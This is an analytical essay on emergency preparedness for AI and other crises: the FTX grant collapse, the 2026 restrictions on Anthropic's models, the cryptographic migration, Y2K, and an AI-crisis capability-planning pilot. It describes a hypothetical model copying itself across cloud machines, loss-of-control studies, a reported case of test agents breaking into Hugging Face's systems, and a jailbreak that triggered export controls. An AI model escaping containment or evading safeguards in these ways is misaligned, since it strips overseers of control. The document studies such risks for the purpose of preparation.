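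Grantees had hired people and signed leases, assuming the money would keep coming. Professional investors had made the same mistake. Sequoia Capital, which had good reason to study FTX's accounts, wrote off an investment of more than $210 million in the company.

The limited help available came from other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had a process for making quick grants between its regular rounds, and directed stranded groups to it. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had to improvise a program to take applications from grantees who had lost money. At the same time, it paused most of its new commitments to work on the long-term future. Its main donors held most of their wealth in Meta shares, which fell by about 64% that year, so it had less money to draw on when grantees needed help.

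A reserve and a second funder would have helped a grantee withstand a funder's collapse. If a group has a reserve worth *R* months of spending and loses a funder that supplied a share *s* of its income, the group can carry on unchanged for *R*/*s* months. A six-month reserve lasts ten months if the funder supplied 60% of the income, and six months if it supplied everything. Having a second funder makes the reserve last longer because the group loses less of its income when one funder collapses.

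The calculation is wrong if the reserve came from the funder that failed. FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover money that the company and its foundation had already given away, and Effective Ventures, a charity at the center of the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. A group that had saved its FTX grant as a reserve could lose it.

None of these precautions requires forecasting fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange. They would help equally if a donor died, lost interest or faced a lawsuit. But they take money and time away from a charity's work, since money kept in the bank isn't spent on research and courting a second funder can take months.

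### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the emergency came from the government. On June 2 President Trump issued an executive order under which companies could let officials examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that he had earlier delayed a version of the order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A company planning its summer releases would reasonably have expected little government interference.

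Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so it shut down both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent rules for when to use it.

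The government was concerned about a reported method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and also present in other companies' models. Officials published neither the order nor their reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that they probably relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The Commerce Department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

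That power was a kind of preparation, and it let officials act within days, but it was poorly suited to the job. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that President Biden's AI export rule would have created a legal category for model weights, which officials might have used instead. The Trump administration had scrapped the rule in May 2025 as a burden on industry. It did not expect to need the rule, and a year later it improvised with a different power.

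Anthropic's most useful asset was control over its own servers, because without it the company could not have complied. It then had to negotiate and build new safeguards at the same time. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, officials allowed some government organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had added guardrails against the problem that Amazon researchers had found. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

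Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. Such controls would have kept the models running for Americans in June, but they would not help if the next order covered every user or if the model failed for a technical reason. A safety team that depends on one company's best model for its research would be better protected by a tested way of switching to another company's model, which would help whatever the cause. The team would lose some quality by switching, and the plan would fail if the government restricted several companies at once, as it nearly did.

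Just Security mentions that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In retrospect this looks like a warning of the order, but that dispute concerned military contracts, and few people inferred from it that a different department would close two commercial models worldwide. Four months after the order, planners still had little information. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

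### A migration planned around quantum computers

Most internet security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, which would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods that most websites use to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. Nobody has built such a machine. Governments planned to replace the vulnerable methods before one existed, and they based their deadlines on forecasts of quantum hardware.

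| Date of decision | Systems covered | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | US systems in general | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| June 2026 | The most important federal systems | New key methods by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |

The first date comes from the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022), and The Hacker News (2026) reports the June deadlines. The third date had a different cause. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They told the government, and on December 5 they announced that they would migrate several years earlier than planned.

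Officials have not named the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged the owners of classified systems to speed up at once. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects outsiders' guesses. One respected engineer inferred from the government's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack a widely used kind of elliptic curve with ordinary computers. If so, deadlines based on forecasts of quantum hardware could be far too late even if the forecasts are accurate.

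The planners' preparation was still useful. NIST, the American standards agency, had begun selecting replacement standards in 2016 and published the first three finalized ones in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). These replacements rest on different mathematics, which does not share the newly found weaknesses. If NIST had waited for clearer signs of a quantum computer before starting, the labs would have had no standardized replacements to migrate to.

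Part of the reason it started early is an argument that the quantum-computing researcher Michele Mosca put as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years some data must stay secret, *y* the years a migration will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old method. There is trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Suppose data must stay secret for ten years and the machine arrives in 2035. The migration should then have been finished in 2025, even though the threat was a decade away. A planner who took this seriously had to begin long before the forecast date, and was therefore less exposed when the forecast stopped mattering. The sudden discovery makes *z* close to zero for anyone who repeats it. Faster migration will protect new messages but not those that someone has already recorded.

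The British flu plan and the quantum migration both prepared for the wrong threat, but the migration was much more useful. Tamiflu lost its value when the virus wasn't influenza, whereas replacing an old algorithm helps against any attacker who would have exploited its weakness. When planners can't predict the source of a threat, strengthening the target is more likely to help than preparing for a particular attacker.

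Luck also helped. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier results in July. One was a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a different type of cipher that the migration largely leaves in place. The other significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Neither affected systems in use, but a stronger attack of either sort would have made the migration much less helpful. In November the company published separate findings on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that the new attack needs vastly more computation than existing ones against those standards, but that researchers will probably improve it.

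The panel recommended combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that any one method can be replaced quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to change algorithms without stopping operations crypto agility. This is almost entirely preparation for unforeseen events, because it helps regardless of which algorithm fails or who breaks it. It also costs money in years when nothing breaks, and few organizations can yet do it well.

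There were already signs in July, when the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing them. Even so, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), approved on October 21, set out NIST's approach to the transition. Six weeks later NIST (2026) called for re-evaluating projections, and Soghoian reports that a more aggressive timeline is coming. Anthropic and OpenAI knew best what their models could do, yet they too had scheduled their own migrations for years in the future. They were following AI progress closely but had not applied it to migration plans that depended on progress in quantum computing.

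The labs and the government are improvising much of the response, including what to disclose and when. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the National Security Agency had shut down the labs' cryptography research and proposed security clearances for any that continues. Independent experts can't check the findings. NIST also has fewer people for the job, and one official told CyberScoop that the agency had made its progress despite recent staff losses.

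### Preparations that leave no story

All these cases are in the record because an unforeseen event occurred, so they are a biased sample of preparations, and the bias can be large. Suppose 100 organizations each spend $1 million preparing for a different emergency. Ten of the emergencies occur, and in five of those the preparation works, saving $16 million each time. Someone who studies only the ten emergencies sees $10 million of spending and $80 million of savings, an eightfold return. But the 100 organizations together spent $100 million to save that $80 million, so on average the preparation lost money.

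The bias can also make preparation look less valuable than it was. Suppose one of the 90 quiet preparations prevented a disaster that would have cost $50 million. The total benefit would then be $130 million, enough to justify the spending, but a historian would probably count the prevented disaster as a false alarm.

The classic dispute of this kind is over the work done on computer dates before the year 2000. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People knew years ahead when the problem would arise, but not what its consequences would be. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and fixing it, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

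Skeptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that had done little to fix the Y2K bug also had few problems, which would mean that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries and businesses relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers had already made for everyone else. Both sides can be partly right, since fixing a power grid's control system may have been worthwhile even if checking every office printer was not.

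Some systems that weren't repaired for the year 2000 did fail, and these failures are better evidence of what the repairs prevented than the quiet night itself. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. The error was hard to notice, but it was local, so it doesn't show whether banks or power stations would have failed together. The whole repair effort cost $300 billion and paid for itself if it removed a 10% chance of $3 trillion in damage, but we can't determine from records of January 2000 whether that chance existed.

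Soghoian fears that the cryptographic migration will now become an upgrade as large as the one in the 1990s, but without the years of planning and testing, and that rushed changes will take down important systems. If that happens, the slow and expensive work of the 1990s will look better by comparison.

Hindsight also distorts these cases. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who weren't told the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that Britain had won judged that the chance had been more than half. Anyone who reads about FTX or the June order now also knows the result. The warnings stand out, and the many similar warnings that came to nothing have been forgotten.

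Comparisons within a case are less vulnerable to these problems. The same pandemic tested Tamiflu, the draft emergency law and the payroll system, so we can see which of them depended on the disease being flu. Including the failed vaccine platforms allows the same kind of comparison. Such comparisons can identify the features that let a preparation carry over to an unexpected event, but they can't show how often such events happen, which funders need to know to decide how much to spend. Funders could start to estimate this rate by listing every preparation they pay for now, with its cost and the event it is meant for, and checking the whole list five years later.

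## Exercises and audits of readiness for AI crises

Planners can learn from past emergencies only about the preparations those emergencies tested. A government can check whether it could handle an AI crisis before one happens, and without predicting which crisis will come. It can audit itself on paper, listing what a crisis would require and checking who could do each task, or it can run an exercise in which the people who would respond act out a crisis or talk it through.

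### The capability-based planning pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried out this kind of audit for AI. They used capability-based planning, as American officials had done with their 15 planning scenarios.

The team collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It chose them for variety rather than likelihood, to avoid a hidden bias like the American emphasis on terrorism. It set three either-or questions for each class. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI system, and whether a human approves the decisive step. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, taking the most severe if several fitted. Four complete sets would make 32 scenarios, so four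 seem to be missing.

The team also listed 65 candidate functions. Each function, such as cutting off a model's computing power, pairs an action with a target. A rater considers one function in one scenario at a time, answers three yes-or-no questions (the gates) and gives two scores.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the function meet a need that arises in the scenario? | Yes or no |
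| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

A "no" on Deployable does not count against a function. It means that the government would have to prepare the function before the crisis.

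### One scenario through the gates

Consider again the unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Mengesha and colleagues published totals rather than ratings for single cases, so the ratings here are illustrative. The rater begins by breaking the story into moments:

- Hour 0: the model copies itself to machines at one cloud company.
- Hour 6: the lab notices and calls the government.
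- Day 2: copies are running at three cloud companies.
- Day 10: copies are running on hacked computers in a dozen countries.

Suppose the function is ordering cloud companies to shut the machines down. The rater looks for the earliest moment when the order is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the order would reach the machines. At hour 0 the government knows nothing. By hour 6 all three conditions hold, so the rater judges the order as if it went out then.

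At that point the order would stop every copy, so its effectiveness score is 3. The order is necessary because nothing else would stop them. Its externalities score is 2 because hospitals and other customers on the same machines would lose service.

To judge whether the order is deployable, the rater considers the last moment before it would become less effective or more harmful, which gives an unprepared government as much time as possible. The order would still work on day 2, but by day 10 it would miss most of the copies. The government therefore has two days to find a legal power, reach the right people at three companies and identify the machines. It probably couldn't do all that without preparation, so the rater judges the order not deployable.

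A second function, putting one agency in charge of the response, might score 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities. It is also necessary, because without it nobody would send the order. A vaccine stockpile would fail the Applicable gate, so the rater would leave its other ratings blank.

The government then chooses a decision rule that suits its goals. The table applies the pilot's five rules to both functions, on the assumption that the raters classed the scenario as existential.

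| Decision rule | What a function needs to pass | Shutdown order | Agency in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Passes | Passes |
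| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, in existential scenarios only | Passes | Passes |

The rater repeats this for all 28 scenarios. A function's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes, and the functions with the highest scores go on the government's list.

### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 functions, each at most twice. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that held in a full study, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

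The five rules agree partly because four of them require an effectiveness of at least 2. Under the stricter decisive-only rule, mobilizing institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32% (about nine). Coordination also has an advantage in any count of this kind, because almost every emergency involves several agencies, while fewer call for a specific function such as shutting down cloud machines.

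Even so, the coordination that Mengesha and colleagues recommend takes few resources. They want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and to check which working contacts they already have with labs, technology vendors and allied regulators. Both steps would be worth taking even if the ranking were wrong.

The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 functions at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government has an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, its chance of having all of them ready is 0.9¹², or about 28%. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99% chance of having each one ready.

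If this is right, a government that prepares most of the functions may gain very little. But the method tends to produce high counts. It counts a function as necessary if other measures the response needs depend on it, so a single chain of detecting a model, deciding what to do and shutting it down can add three to the total. The gate also has no intermediate value for a response that goes badly but still limits the harm. On the other hand, nobody has rated the remaining 52 functions, and some may also be necessary.

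The classes also differed in how much a government could improvise. In 62% of pairings of a function with a loss-of-control scenario, the government needed the function but couldn't have fielded it without preparation. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological weapons and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since health and cybersecurity agencies already respond to outbreaks and hacking, while no agency has much practice at recapturing an AI system.

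In one scenario, called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 functions was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list is incomplete or an emergency response could not solve the problem. In the second case, the crisis would have to be prevented.

The team treats the rankings as tentative, and a full study would take a lot of work. Sixty-five functions in 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairings, each with five ratings, so a single complete set has up to 9,100 ratings. The team experimented with language models as raters, but experts would first have to check that the models' judgments were sound. The experts would be guessing too about functions that no government has ever used.

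The method has other limits that more raters would not fix. It identifies what a government would need but doesn't assess what a particular government already has. It gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios implicitly assigns probabilities. It produces a rough order of priority but no budget, so a function that costs $1 million can rank beside one that costs $1 billion. It also gives no guidance on when to invest, so a government that expected dangerous systems in 2028 would get the same list as one that expected them in 2045.

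### Studies of particular threats

Earlier studies looked closely at a few threats. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government would cope with loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they wrote a detailed scenario, asked how officials would detect the danger and respond, and looked for gaps.

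In the loss-of-control story, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline with staff who can recognize an AI emergency. They also wanted regular interviews with lab employees, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit and regular drills.

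The story begins with AI already making research two to three times faster, close to the doubling METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026. People could see in 2024 that the employees had no one to call, even without forecasting when AI would speed up research this much.

In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found more basic gaps. Governments and companies did not share a definition of loss of control or agree on its warning signs. There was no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, though Gomez and colleagues tried to provide one the following year with their escalation criteria. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring. Containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone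 noticed. Somani and colleagues advised developers to set out how they would escalate an incident and to practice doing so regularly.

A study of one threat can uncover a gap as specific as a missing hotline. The pilot's larger table is for comparing that hotline with a function that would help in a different kind of crisis, which a study of one threat can't do.

### Networks built before and during a crisis

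One of the pilot's arguments for preparing contacts in advance is that people in past crises built response networks only once the crisis had started. Mengesha and colleagues take this from Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. The comparison supports a more qualified view. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers, forums and emergency procedures but "rarely create them from scratch".

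WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Private companies and the recently created National Cyber Security Centre led the early response in Britain, and much of the information passed through informal contacts. By the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name, but some hospital trusts had shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. No international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to deal with the attack, and it led to little international governance.

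A planner who can't prepare both information sharing and legal authority should probably start with legal authority, because it takes much longer to create. Engineers who have never met can start sharing information within hours. Chatham House cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on a group of refrigerant gases as a good example of preparing legal authority early. Its drafters had the text ready years before governments could agree on it, which sped up the final agreement in 2016. Chatham House suggests drafting AI agreements in the same way, and giving governments emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

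The evidence is limited to three main cases, which Chatham House chose because the responses to them differed. It is also more about which rules governments adopt after a crisis than how they limit the damage on the first day.

### Britain's scenarios and its capabilities assessment

Britain has AI scenarios and a national audit of emergency response, but they are not yet closely connected. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes five scenarios. They range from Slow Burn, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, to Take-Off, in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The three in between differ in, for example, how well security measures work and how many people lose their jobs. None is assigned a probability, and none includes new action by the British government, so departments can test their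 own policies against each one.

Mengesha and colleagues object that these scenarios describe possible worlds but not what a government would need to be able to do in them. They compared the five worlds with their own set of crises and judged that each crisis could occur in at least two. A department can therefore justify preparing without assuming one particular future. But Slow Burn rules out most of the crises, so officials confident of that future would have good reason to spend less.

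The audit, the National Capabilities Assessment, covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For the first time, it also had a dedicated red team to challenge the assessment. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office doesn't specify the "systemic findings" it says it is now addressing, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would matter in an AI crisis.

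The assessors measured preparedness against the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios. Since the national risk assessment leaves out many novel AI emergencies, Britain could do well on all 23 capabilities and still be unprepared for an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues consider the national risk assessment Britain's only active route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. They also note that no department is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to consider several scenarios for each one, and plans to apply the results from 2027.

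### Exercises at AI companies

American officials and companies have practiced together since at least June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Afterward, participants thought such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Two years later, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

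In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for what would follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Their scenarios cover both the harm and the public and political revolt afterwards. The companies are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

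Some of this could benefit everyone. If engineers discover in an exercise that they need six hours to shut a model down, they can fix the problem before an emergency. Wasil and colleagues also recommended more briefings for officials on AI risks, and a Congress that understood the technology would probably write better emergency laws.

But a company that rehearses a backlash could count the exercise as a success if Congress rejects a ban, even if the power stays off for a week. It also has a reason to keep the six hours secret, since regulators and customers would want to know about them. And if AI companies give most of the briefings, lawmakers will learn about the crisis from the businesses they may need to regulate. Bank supervision is a better model. In American stress tests, the Federal Reserve writes the scenarios and publishes each large bank's results. An AI regulator could similarly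 choose the scenario, watch the exercise and record what went wrong.

### What an exercise can and can't reveal

Most of these exercises are tabletop exercises, in which participants describe what they would do instead of doing it. They are popular because they are flexible and avoid the logistical challenges of full-scale exercises, according to *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a review of their use in emergency medicine. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* describes separate benefits for staff, who practice using the plans, and for their organization, which gets a list of gaps in its planning, training and resources.

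Tabletop exercises are good at revealing missing authority and unclear responsibility. For example, participants may discover within minutes that they disagree about which official can order a cloud company to shut machines down, which is a serious problem. But the exercises are a poor test of whether the shutdown would work, because participants only discuss it.

A smooth exercise is weak evidence that an organization is ready. Suppose a gap would show up in a fraction *q* of all possible crises. The chance that *n* exercises on randomly chosen crises reveal it is

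1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Three exercises have a 58% chance of revealing a gap that matters in a quarter of crises, and eight have a 90% chance. If a gap matters in only one crisis in 20, eight exercises have about a 34% chance of revealing it. Organizers can improve these odds by choosing very different scenarios, as the pilot did.

Exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organizers decide that one happens. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months, but their rehearsals aren't evidence for that date. An exercise therefore can't settle how much to spend. Suppose one shows that no agency can order a shutdown. Creating that power would cost $2 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if a model escaped. It would be worth the money if the chance of needing the power while it lasts is above 0.4%. Participants can help estimate the cost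 and the damage, but the government has to estimate the probability some other way.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

Researchers have studied exercises more in medicine than in AI policy, and the results are encouraging but indirect. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites research in which exercises improved health workers' teamwork, knowledge and self-confidence. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot at a Saudi hospital with people acting as patients, concluded that drills can improve decision-making and the sorting of patients by urgency. It measured both in the simulation, so the improvements may not carry over to a real disaster. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* found too little research to know whether the usual ways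 of assessing exercises work.

Real emergencies are harder to interpret. When two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in 2013, the city's hospitals and emergency services had practiced for mass casualties, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. But there were already medical tents near the finish line and several major trauma centers close by, so nobody can tell how many people would have died without the practice.

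The response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing is clearer evidence of how exercises fail. A year earlier, Greater Manchester's emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack, and the police officer who was meant to coordinate the response became so overloaded that the other services struggled to get through. The same thing happened on the night of the bombing, and fire crews took more than two hours to arrive. The exercise had revealed the problem, but the services hadn't fixed it. Similarly, by June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, British officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from a 2016 flu exercise.

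An organization can check for this failure before an emergency. After each exercise, it can assign every gap an owner and a deadline, then repeat the scenario unannounced six months later. If officials still can't say who may order the shutdown, they will benefit more from fixing that gap than from running a new scenario.

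## How funders, labs and governments divide their effort

Fixing a gap that an exercise reveals takes money, staff and authority, which most organizations have already committed elsewhere. Public budgets and grant databases sort spending by subject or recipient, not by whether the work depends on a forecast, so outsiders have to infer how much goes to trend-based planning and how much to preparation for unforeseen events.

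### Funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest foundation in AI safety. Its AI grants go mainly to technical research, policy work and bringing new people into the field. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. Most of that research doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, though much of it assumes that future systems will resemble today's language models. Later that year the foundation was recruiting for a team called Short Timelines Special Projects, whose work is presumably most useful if advanced AI arrives soon.

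Coefficient Giving mostly advises donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who keep their money until a grant is ready. In an emergency it could spend whatever those donors agreed to release, an amount that can't be determined from its past grant totals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, most of them for AI work. Its main round takes several months. Applicants who can't wait may ask for a speculation grant, which a single grantor can approve from an individual budget. Evaluators in the main round examine these grants more closely after the money has gone out, and grantors whose choices they rate highly get more to give away.

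Other programs exist mainly to make grants quickly. Lightspeed Grants, which opened in 2023 with about $5 million, promised urgent applicants an answer within two weeks. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for opportunities that arise at short notice. Both are small compared with the AI companies they are concerned with. At its summer 2026 rate, Anthropic would have spent the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million on computing in about eight hours.

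Fast decisions let more bad projects through. Suppose a quick look picks a worthwhile project 60% of the time, and an eight-week review does so 80% of the time. The review is better only if a project keeps more than three quarters of its value over those eight weeks. If the value declines exponentially, it must take longer than about 19 weeks to halve. Most research meets that condition, but advising officials during a crisis does not.

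The review looks better if bad grants can do harm, for instance by publicizing a dangerous method. If a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, the quick look has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the review has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The review is worth waiting for as long as the delay removes less than two thirds of both the benefit and the harm.

Money held for emergencies also has a cost. Suppose a dollar spent a year late does 10% less good. Let *p* be the chance of an emergency during the year, and *m* the good a dollar does in an emergency compared with a dollar spent now. Holding the dollar is worthwhile if

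*pm* + 0.9(1 − *p*) > 1

A dollar must do at least 2.9 times as much good in an emergency as it does now if the chance of an emergency is 5%, but only 1.4 times as much if the chance is 20%.

A funder can avoid part of this cost by arranging in advance how to approve urgent grants and leaving the money invested. The foundation with $10 million could settle payment details ahead of time and let two board members approve grants of up to $250,000 within 48 hours. The full board would review their choices each quarter. But this works only if the investments are easy to sell and haven't just collapsed, as several donors' holdings did around the time of the FTX bankruptcy.

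### AI companies

Outsiders know even less about how labs divide their effort. Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Some of it is in measurements Anthropic published in September 2026.

Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12%. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), puts the share of research and development that Claude leads at 26%, which must be a share of something other than compute.

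One week is too short to establish a trend, and share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. An interpretability experiment may need thousands of chips, while a plan for shutting down a stolen model mostly needs engineers and lawyers. A company could therefore double its emergency planning without changing the 6% figure.

The measurements are still useful as signposts. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. They also expected labs to be reluctant to publish data on it unless others did too, for fear of competitors and regulators. Anthropic published its figures anyway, but planners also need its rivals' figures, calculated in the same way.

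Outside evaluators can check some of what a company reports. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know about the redactions.

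Anthropic has agreed to host independent evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and would report incidents. This would be valuable preparation for unforeseen events, because the evaluators would be there, and already know the company's systems, when something went wrong. The arrangement is still mostly a plan, and labs have not always carried out such plans. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

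In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, a group of AI agents broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The think tank CNAS describes it as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their isolated testing environment. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation. These are better evidence of readiness than a safety framework or a private rehearsal, because they cover a real incident in which staff had to respond without a script. Other labs can learn from them, but nobody knows how well those labs would have coped.

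The incident also affected the debate about trends. In a September essay calling for slower progress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited two developments. AI had begun to build its own successors, a trend he had been following for some time, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which was unforeseen.

### Governments

Government budgets for AI safety are modest and go largely to testing models. Congress allowed the American AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. Responding to an AI emergency would fall largely to agencies for cybersecurity, health and policing, whose budgets rarely list AI spending separately. Adding up the published AI budgets would therefore leave out much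 of what a government could use in a crisis and wouldn't show how little of that capacity anyone has adapted to AI.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) advises the American government to build three capacities: awareness of what new models can do, policy it can change quickly, and readiness to contain incidents. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and writing contingency plans for particular scenarios. Officials would also plan how to require testing and information from companies, but would impose those requirements only if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate.

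CNAS makes this case to an administration that dislikes regulation. It argues that a badly handled disaster could set AI back the way Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, so preparation protects innovation too. The argument is reasonable, and later events have strengthened it. A contingency plan might not have prevented the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but it could have given officials a narrower option.

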